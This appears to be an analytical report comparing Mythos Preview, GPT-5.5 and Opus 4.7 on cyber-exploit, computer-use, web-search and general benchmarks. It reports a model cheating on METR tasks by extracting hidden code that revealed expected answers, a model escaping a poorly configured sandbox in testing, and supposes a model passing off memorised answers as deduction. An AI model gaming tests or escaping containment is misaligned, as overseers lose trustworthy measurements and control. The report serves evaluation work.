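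Other tests show no decline. In Firefox, Opus 4.7 produced three working exploits in 250 trials, about as many as Opus 4.6, and gained partial control more often. Cheng and colleagues also tested Claude models on simulated thefts from 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Real attackers had robbed these contracts in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit one of the hardest contracts.

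Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 contracts when Cheng and colleagues counted its best of eight attempts at each. The simulated thefts were worth $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model's. The number of successes is a better guide than the dollar total, because with so few contracts, one or two valuable ones can account for most of a gap in dollars.

### Attacks on simulated networks

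A capture-the-flag challenge is a security puzzle in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. By April, Cybench, a public set of 40 such challenges from four competitions, was too easy for the newest models. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic dropped the test from the Opus 4.8 card.

AISI has its own, harder challenges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could solve before April 2025. GPT-5.5 later did better than Mythos Preview on a range of AISI's challenges, according to Axios.

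These puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company may require dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore built simulated networks (cyber ranges). One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

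Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial site. It got stuck in the office systems before reaching the industrial equipment, so the result doesn't show whether it could attack such equipment. Anthropic also reports that, in tests by outside testers, the model could use known weaknesses to escape from a poorly configured sandbox but found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date.

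In AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, the model finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. This result was the basis for the view that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equal, and a difference of one attempt in ten is no evidence against that. But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and according to Epoch AI, the Project Glasswing partners had received a stronger one on 7 April.

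AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, while GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, no other model had finished "Cooling Tower".

The later results favor Mythos Preview, but ten attempts each are too few to establish a lead. If two equally good models succeeded in nine of 20 attempts between them, they would split the successes 6–3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI's other tasks don't show a clear difference either. On its six longest puzzles, which would each take a human expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

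AISI warns that its simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have no security staff or software to counter an attack, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but that these tests can't show whether it could break into well-defended ones.

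### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

The evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead at finding new flaws is weaker. Anthropic's best-known examples are real discoveries, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. People and automated tools had missed these flaws for decades, but another model given the same time and money might have found them too.

Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to a controlled comparison. It gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. Anthropic chose starting points where it knew that some input would cause a crash, so the flaws are not strictly new, but the model has to find them without hints. The model earns points for causing a crash and more for gaining control of the program.

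Mythos Preview made at least some progress on 76.7% of the 830 targets (about 640), twice the 38.5% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic describes as roughly equal to Opus 4.7 on this test. Mythos Preview reached the highest grade on 12 targets, while neither Opus model reached it on any. The gap between 640 and 12 again shows how much harder it is to exploit a flaw than to find one. GPT-5.5 has no score on this test.

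Epoch AI looked for signs of Mythos Preview's effect outside the laboratory. Across 21 organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview's skill may explain some of this increase, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

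The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Results from one unusually well-checked program can't settle whether Mythos Preview was far ahead, but this is one of the few cases where other AI tools had searched the same code first.

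Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is unclear. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with a 90% range of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (with a range of one to five). Those ranges overlap, and the ExploitGym results suggest that Mythos Preview's lead in developing exploits was larger for browsers than for the Linux kernel.

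### What the public could actually use

The scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 overstate what an ordinary customer could do with either model. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 through a program for approved security researchers, with its safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters on and used ordinary prompts, the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit, 88.2% of them before the model had taken any action.

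Anthropic's filters had a similar effect on Opus 4.7. Its CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1% with them on, and it scored zero in the Firefox test.

The argument that a public model had made the restriction pointless therefore depends on how reliable OpenAI's filters are. If they work well, the public did not have access to GPT-5.5's full cyber ability, and Anthropic might have been able to sell Mythos Preview safely behind filters of its own. If attackers can get around them, GPT-5.5's release gave them much of what Anthropic was withholding, though less help with breaking through a browser's defenses. The ExploitGym test used only ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how well the filters would block someone trying to get around them.

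## How close were the three at using a computer and searching the web?

In April 2026 the three models were nearly tied at operating a desktop computer. Mythos Preview scored 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 78.0%, so the highest and lowest scores were about six tasks apart. After Anthropic repaired its test setup, Mythos Preview's score rose by more than three times that gap. The models were further apart on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 2.5 points and Opus 4.7 by 7.6, but GPT-5.5 Pro beat all three.

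### How OSWorld-Verified works

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to the same starting state before each attempt. The tasks use ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP, and about a quarter need more than one program.

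The model receives an instruction and a screenshot of the desktop. It replies with an action, such as clicking or typing text, and gets a new screenshot. This continues until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. Thirty of the original tasks are impossible, and the model gets credit for those only if it declares them impossible. Anthropic allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 steps per task.

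In one task, the user wants help "getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The model has to infer that this means cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognize returning visitors. It could then open Chrome's settings, search the list of sites with stored data for Amazon and delete the entries, checking after each click that the screen has changed as expected. When the model marks the task as finished, a script reads Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine to see whether the Amazon cookies are gone. The script checks only the final state, so the model can take any route through the menus.

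The scripts sometimes rejected correct work. In one task, the user asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. A model could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone, and the script should have accepted both. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, or had stopped working because websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. The team mostly repaired the scripts rather than the tasks, so that new scores would stay roughly comparable with old ones.

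All three models scored above the human baseline of 72.36%, but this doesn't show that they were better than people who know the software. The baseline comes from computer science students who had not used the programs before, and half of the tasks took them less than two minutes. XLANG Lab kept the baseline from the original benchmark, so some of the students' failures may have been due to scripts that the team later repaired.

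### Too close to rank

Anthropic's later runs used 361 tasks. On a test of that size, the scores would be about 287 completed tasks for Mythos Preview, 284 for GPT-5.5 and 282 for Opus 4.7. By the simple binomial formula, each score has a standard error of a little over 2 points, which is larger than the 1.6-point gap between the highest and lowest scores.

The more exact formula for models that took the same test does not establish the ranking either. If each score came from a single run, the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would reach two standard errors only if their results differed on about eight tasks or fewer. Each model failed more than 70 tasks, and two different models are very unlikely to fail almost exactly the same ones.

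OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 in its own harness, and a different harness can easily change a score by a point or two. The April scores show that the three models were at a similar level, but they don't show which was best.

### How Mythos Preview gained 5.8 points

In June, a comparison table by R&D World (2026) gave Mythos Preview 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified and cited the model's April system card, but that card reports 79.6%. The June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 explains the difference. Anthropic had rerun Mythos Preview with an improved setup and found that it had been "underreporting" the model's performance.

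The two improvements, a repaired zoom tool and a higher output limit per turn, had also raised Opus 4.7's score in May. The zoom bug had affected actions sent together in a batch.

Both changes could plausibly matter this much. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that inaccurate clicks contributed to more than 75% of the failures they examined. Newer models click much more accurately, but they still benefit from zooming in. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating small buttons and icons in high-resolution screenshots, Mythos Preview scored 79.5% without tools and 92.8% when it could crop and analyze the image. The old output limit of 16,000 tokens, or about 12,000 words, may also have cut the model off during long reasoning. Anthropic did not report how much each change contributed.

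| OSWorld-Verified (score in %) | April | After the changes | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 79.6 | 85.4 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | – | – |

The same model completed about 21 more tasks in the second test than in the first, a gain 3.6 times the spread among all three models in April. Ranking the models by their April scores would therefore have meant relying on differences much smaller than an error Anthropic had not yet noticed.

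The new scores allow a better comparison between the two Claude models, since both had the repaired tool and the higher limit. Mythos Preview leads by 2.6 points, or about nine tasks. That is only about one standard error if we treat the scores as independent, so it is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was slightly better.

Its lead over GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. The gap between 85.4% and 78.7% is more than two standard errors, which would be fairly good evidence of a real difference if the conditions had been the same. But OpenAI's figure is still the one from April. OpenAI's setup may not have had the same faults as Anthropic's, but it might have had others, and fixing them could have raised GPT-5.5's score too.

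Outside results suggest that Anthropic's repaired setup is sound. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies results verified by the benchmark's own team, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% from a single run in August, one point above the 85.0% from Anthropic's tests in R&D World's table. The best system on Yutori's list reached 90.2%, so there was still some room to improve on Mythos Preview's score.

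A harder version, OSWorld 2.0, came out in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, it has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. That is roughly 50 times the median for the original tasks. Scripts check many points in each task, and a model must pass every check to complete the task. Longer tasks should make it easier to tell strong models apart, but scores based on so few tasks have a larger standard error.

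### Using software without a mouse

Toolathlon tests the related skill of working through software tools instead of clicking on a screen. Its 108 tasks involve office work, online shops and data analysis. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview completed 61.1% and Opus 4.7 59.3%. OpenAI reports 55.6% for GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview's 5.5-point lead over GPT-5.5 is again too small to be strong evidence that it is better at these tasks. Anthropic estimates that its version of the test gives scores about 3 points higher than the published version, which could account for more than half of the lead. The standard error of each score is also nearly 5 points. About a quarter of the tasks are impossible to complete as published, so the models were closer to the highest possible score than they appear.

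### Finding obscure facts online

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. A question might describe a little-known research paper only by where its authors had studied and worked. Each answer is short and easy to check, but a single search is unlikely to find it. The model has to look for candidates, read about each one, rule most out and search again.

| BrowseComp | Score (%) | Questions answered correctly |
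|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1 | 1,141 |
| Mythos Preview | 86.9 | 1,100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | 1,069 |
| Opus 4.7 | 79.3 | 1,004 |

With this many questions, each score has a standard error of only about 1 point. Even by the cautious formula for separate tests, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 is about five times the standard error of the difference, too large to be chance. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is a little under two times the standard error, and GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Mythos Preview is about two and a half times.

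R&D World lists Mythos Preview at 87.9% on BrowseComp, a point higher than the figure in the April card. The higher figure could be a misprint or the result of a later run, and it would not change the order in the table.

Opus 4.7 also scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which got 83.7%. Opus 4.6 answered about 56 more questions correctly, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Opus 4.7 may have been worse at searching, or it may have had a smaller token allowance, which strongly affects scores on this test.

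Anthropic ran Mythos Preview at maximum effort, with context compaction and a limit of 3 million tokens per question, as on Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy rose with the token limit, because a higher limit lets a model follow up more candidates before it has to answer.

Dividing the work among several copies of a model also raises scores. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% by itself and 93.3% when a lead copy could assign parts of the search to other copies. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5% with several agents. These gains of 4 to 5 points are larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and either OpenAI model.

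This matters most for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 5.7 points more than the standard GPT-5.5. The Pro version costs six times as much per token, and its advantage is about as large as the gain Mythos 5 got from extra agents. Its first place may therefore be due more to how much computing OpenAI used on each question than to the underlying model. Mythos Preview worked as a single agent and might have caught up with similar help. The Pro score is still fair for a customer who only wants the right answer, since OpenAI sold that version.

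### How many answers did Mythos Preview already know?

Some BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web, and Anthropic thinks its training data probably included some of them. It couldn't easily identify the leaked answers, so it ran the test without tools or thinking. Mythos Preview scored 24.0% in that test, or about 304 questions. Its score was 15.1%, or at most about 191 questions, when only transcripts of up to 5,000 tokens were counted.

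The lower figure is the better upper bound on memorization because a model that has memorized an answer can write it down, normally within 5,000 tokens. With thinking turned off, the model can still reason in the text of its answer, as it did in some of the longer transcripts. The true figure could be even lower, since a short correct answer can also come from general knowledge or a lucky guess.

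Even so, the 15.1% estimate could be too low. A model might remember some answers only after thinking for a while, or recognize them when they appear in a search result. It could also present a remembered answer as the result of a long deduction. The test also doesn't cover leaked answers that the model finds online while searching. When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked websites that discuss the exam, but it doesn't mention a blocklist for BrowseComp.

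We can estimate how much memorization might have affected the score. If Mythos Preview had memorized the answers to 15.1% of the questions and got them all right in the main test, removing those questions would leave it with 71.8 points out of 84.9, or 84.6%. This is 2.3 points below its published score and almost the same as GPT-5.5's 84.4%. But GPT-5.5 may have memorized some answers too, so a fair comparison would have to filter both scores the same way.

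On the harsher assumption that Mythos Preview would have failed all of those questions without remembering the answers, its score would be 71.8%, below Opus 4.7's. That assumption is very unlikely to be true, because the model could presumably have found most of the answers by searching, as it did for most of the other questions.

### A fifth of the tokens at five times the price

Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by only 3.2 points on BrowseComp. Anthropic considered the test close to saturated with its search tools, so it also compared how many tokens the models used. In its best run, Mythos Preview averaged 226,000 tokens per question, about a fifth of the 1.11 million that Opus 4.6 used.

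Mythos Preview used fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, but its list price per token was five times as high for both input and output. If both models used a similar mix of input and output tokens, a question cost almost exactly the same with either one. Mythos Preview was slightly more accurate, and it probably answered sooner unless it produced tokens much more slowly.

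## Do the models keep the same order when one tester runs them all?

Outside testers mostly ranked GPT-5.5 slightly above Opus 4.7, though Opus 4.7 ranked higher on some tests, including one that penalizes wrong answers and one where people vote for the response they prefer. Almost none of these testers could run Mythos Preview, because Anthropic restricted access to it. The evidence for its leads outside cybersecurity therefore comes from Anthropic's own measurements.

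### What the companies' tables compare

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview at max effort for most tests, while OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh. Effort alone can matter as much as the choice of model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) covers tests of GPT-5.5 at five effort levels. On the firm's general index, GPT-5.5 at xhigh led Opus 4.7 by three points, but at medium it equaled Opus 4.7 at max.

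Copying a rival's score from another source adds another difference in test conditions. On the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem proof-writing contest, Anthropic reports 97.6% for Mythos Preview and lists GPT-5.4 at 95.2%. Anthropic followed the grading method of MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests, and checked its setup by running Opus 4.6. The model scored 42.3%, compared with 47.0% in MathArena's own test. Anthropic's setup therefore scored its own model 4.7 points lower than MathArena did with nearly the same method, a gap about twice Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4.

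Each company also chose which tests to publish. In the summary table at the top of its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI gives scores for Opus 4.7 in seven rows, and GPT-5.5 scores higher in all seven. The full tables further down have 20 rows with scores for both models. Opus 4.7 scores higher in eight of those, including a test of financial analysis, where it gets 64.4% to GPT-5.5's 60.0%.

Mythos Preview has fewer results to compare. Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, found nine benchmarks that both companies had reported, and judged that Mythos Preview led on six. The nine don't include mathematics, where the companies reported their new models' scores on different tests. Anthropic published the Olympiad result, and OpenAI published results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on FrontierMath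 by 51.7% to 43.8% in the easier tiers and by 35.4% to 22.9% in the hardest.

### GraphWalks: similar labels, different tests

One of Buntz's six leads comes from GraphWalks, which tests how well a model works with a very long input. The input lists connections between points, and each point is named by a string of random-looking characters. In the main version, the model starts from one point and has to find all the points a given number of steps away, a procedure called breadth-first search. In another version, it has to find every point with a connection leading to a given point.

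The answer is a set of points, so the score has to reflect both omissions and false additions. GraphWalks uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (correct points listed) / (points listed + points in the true answer)

If the true answer has ten points and the model lists eight, six of them correct, the score is 12/18, or about 67%. The formula gives 0/0 when the true answer is empty and the model correctly lists nothing. The published scoring gives such an answer 0, while Anthropic gives it full marks. Anthropic also rewrote the instructions to ask for points exactly *N* steps away, because the original could be read as asking for any point up to *N* steps away.

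The companies' scores cover different input lengths as well, in tokens:

| GraphWalks, breadth-first search (F1 in %) | 256,000 | 256,000 to 1 million | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | – | 80.0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | – | 45.4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.9 | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | – | 38.7 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 21.4 | 9.4 |

Buntz's table lists Mythos Preview's 80.0 beside GPT-5.5's 45.4, a lead of nearly 35 points, with a warning about the comparison. The 80.0 includes shorter and presumably easier inputs than the 45.4 does. Mythos Preview's lead shrinks to about 6 points against GPT-5.5's other score, 73.7, but that comparison favors GPT-5.5 because the 73.7 covers only the shortest inputs in the range.

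GPT-5.4 has a score in every column, so its results give a rough way to estimate GPT-5.5's missing score for the whole range. GPT-5.4's score for the whole range is about 23% of the way up from its score at 1 million tokens to its score at 256,000. If the same were true of GPT-5.5, it would get about 52%, which is 28 points below Mythos Preview. This estimate calls for caution because Opus 4.6 scored lower on the whole range than on the longest inputs alone. That shouldn't happen if length were the only difference, so other test conditions must have changed too.

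Mythos Preview probably leads on this test. GPT-5.5 would catch up only if Anthropic's scoring and clearer instructions raised scores by more than 6 points even on the shortest inputs. Outsiders can't easily check this, because half of the problems in Anthropic's range are longer than the 1 million tokens its public API accepts.

Opus 4.7's 3.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 at 256,000 tokens is less certain. OpenAI seems to have copied Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic says it used the corrected scoring for earlier Claude models too, so the two scores may have been calculated under different rules. GPT-5.5 led on MRCR, another long-input test in OpenAI's tables, in which the model has to pick out one particular passage among eight similar ones in a long conversation. On inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% and Opus 4.7 scored 59.2%.

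### GPT-5.5 against Opus 4.7 on other people's tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of ten tests. In April 2026 these included Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of Terminal-Bench tasks, and tests of customer service, office work and scientific programming. GPT-5.5 scored 60, while Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 57. On eight of Artificial Analysis's evaluations, only Gemini or other OpenAI models scored above GPT-5.5, so its lead doesn't come from one unusual result.

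Despite the three-point lead on average, the order reverses on some measures. The clearest case is the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level factual questions. GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly, the highest share of any model, but it usually answered even when it didn't know. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions a model didn't get right. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Opus 4.7, which more often admitted that it didn't know.

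*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports a second measure that subtracts points for wrong answers, on which Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 26 to 20. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, or 37% of all questions. Since 57 minus 37 is 20, the penalty seems to be one point per wrong answer. Working backward from Opus 4.7's score gives about 46% correct and 20% wrong. The two models would tie if the penalty were about two thirds of a point. On this evidence, GPT-5.5 is the better choice for someone who can easily check answers, and Opus 4.7 may be better for someone who can't.

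GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are closer on office work in Artificial Analysis's tests than in OpenAI's. On OpenAI's GDPval, which uses tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's work won or tied 84.9% of comparisons and Opus 4.7's 80.3%. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and ranks models with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. In April, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by about 30 points, equivalent to winning roughly 54% of direct comparisons. A later DeepLearning.AI review, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, lists the two models as tied at 63%.

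On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5's lead was larger. Each puzzle shows a few examples of colored grids before and after a change, and the model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the test, verifies scores on puzzles that it doesn't publish. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% (102 of 120 puzzles) and Opus 4.7 scored 75.8% (91). The gap is a little under two standard errors even by the cautious formula for separate tests, so it is probably real.

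The order of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 depends on the coding test. Opus 4.7 led on SWE-bench Pro, but GPT-5.5 came first on DeepSWE. Memorization of SWE-bench Pro's public solutions could explain the reversal, or GPT-5.5 may be better at the longer solutions that DeepSWE requires. GPT-5.5 also led on Artificial Analysis' selection of Terminal-Bench tasks, as it did on the official leaderboard when both models used the same harness.

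Opus 4.7 outscores GPT-5.5 on Scale AI's MCP Atlas, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by choosing and combining outside software tools. OpenAI's announcement included Scale AI's results, with Opus 4.7 at 79.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.2% and GPT-5.5 at 75.3%. Scale AI reported all the scores after the same update to the test, so this order is more trustworthy than one assembled from company documents. The 3.8-point gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could still be partly chance.

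Human voters also favor Claude on Arena, where visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories in late April, while GPT-5.5 at high effort ranked seventh for text and ninth for web development. Voters may reward tone and layout as well as correctness. The GPT-5.5 rankings also use a lower effort setting than OpenAI's published scores, which may explain some of the difference.

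### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Averaging raw percentages would be unfair, because 50% on a hard test can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Roughly, it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

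where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Near 0% or 100% the curve is almost flat, so those scores provide little information.

The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI gives these estimates for the April models:

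| Epoch Capabilities Index | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 2.7 points. The best available models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the lead equals a little over two months of progress. The two models' intervals overlap slightly, so this ranking is likely but not certain.

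This index isn't wholly independent of the companies either, because it includes some scores from developers' own reports, which may be selective. Epoch AI tries to limit the bias by adding results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which publish scores even when they're unfavorable to the developer.

Mythos Preview is not in the general index. Epoch AI requires results on at least four of the benchmarks it uses, and Mythos Preview may not have had enough public scores to qualify. It does appear in the cyber index discussed earlier, which uses a different set of tests.

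### Who tested Mythos Preview?

Anthropic says that METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before release, and that it used their findings in its risk assessment. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can do long tasks by themselves. Government testers examined Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, and the exploit benchmarks described above included all three models. Among tests designed by outside groups, those benchmarks provide the best evidence of how Mythos Preview compares with GPT-5.5, but they cover only cybersecurity.

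Other outside testers, whom Anthropic doesn't name, gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning research problem. The task's designers had identified five key insights needed to solve it. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic reports an estimate that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement the ideas Mythos Preview found.

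The result probably understates what the model could do, because the testers had little time and could run only a few experiments. But the task suited AI unusually well, because it had a clear goal and gave quick feedback on each attempt. The testers also saw weaknesses that a benchmark score can hide: the model judged poorly which ideas were good and was too confident in its conclusions. They published no result for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

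Organizations that run public leaderboards normally buy access like any customer, or get it from the developer shortly before launch, as Artificial Analysis did with GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was not for sale, and partners limited to cybersecurity work could not simply run a general benchmark and publish the score. As a result, the Artificial Analysis, ARC-AGI-2, Arena and MCP Atlas leaderboards could include only two of the three April models.

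Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview, and outsiders compared it with GPT-5.5. These results can be combined to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 only when both use the same test under similar conditions. Mythos Preview's 13.5-point lead over Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, for example, can't be converted into points on ARC-AGI-2 or the Artificial Analysis index. Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.7 on every benchmark in this comparison, so a broad index would almost certainly have placed it above Opus 4.7. Whether the index would also have placed it above GPT-5.5 depends on how large its lead over Opus 4.7 would have been on the index's own tests.

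### METR's time horizons

METR's measure might have settled this, because it covers general software work and METR had access to Mythos Preview. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model should complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually much longer than the model takes.

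METR first pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the result. METR then runs the model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

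where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For a model with a horizon of eight hours and *b* equal to 1, the curve predicts 80% success on two-hour tasks and 20% on 32-hour tasks.

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, presumably because the new estimate was near or above that limit. A model's horizon is the task length at which it starts failing half the time. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data and the estimate depends heavily on a few results. The early version may also have been weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, as it was on the cyber tests.

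As of August 2026, METR had not published time horizons for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two models the public could buy. It named both as omissions, explaining that it has limited staff time and gives priority to measurements needed for risk assessments. Of the three models, only Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't buy, had an estimate.

Time horizons for their predecessors give a weak hint. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and predicted about 16 for Mythos Preview before METR had published a result. Smith, in an AI-generated news report, put GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours under METR's standard scoring. If both figures are right, Opus 4.6 had a much longer time horizon than GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5's lead on the general indexes therefore may not carry over to time horizons.

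The uncertainty is large even for horizons below 16 hours. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Intervals that wide would overlap unless the two models' horizons were very different.

The way a tester scores cheating can change a result more than sampling error does. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes raised the estimate beyond 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

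The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect all models similarly, so it matters less for ranking them than for estimating how long a task any of them can handle.

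The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The April models were probably past that range, at lengths where a longer horizon does reflect harder tasks.

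In November, METR's researchers returned to the problem of measuring strong models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### What the same money would buy

The comparisons so far mostly leave out cost, but a customer who chose the cheaper model could spend the savings on more effort or more attempts. Running the full Artificial Analysis index cost $3,357 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh and $5,117 with Opus 4.7 at max, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. GPT-5.5 scored higher for about a third less money even though its output tokens cost 20% more, so it must have used far fewer of them.

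The difference in cost is greater at equal scores. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 4.7's 57 points for about $1,200, a quarter of what Opus 4.7 cost at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same score for about $900. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to xhigh added three points and nearly tripled the cost. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 cost $1.87 per puzzle, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $13.62 and scored 0.4 points lower.

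Nobody has published the cost of running the index on Mythos Preview, but its list prices allow an estimate. Its tokens cost five times as much as Opus 4.7's, so a run using the same number of tokens would cost about $25,600. If it used only as many tokens as GPT-5.5, the run would cost between $14,000 and $16,800, depending on the mix of input and output.

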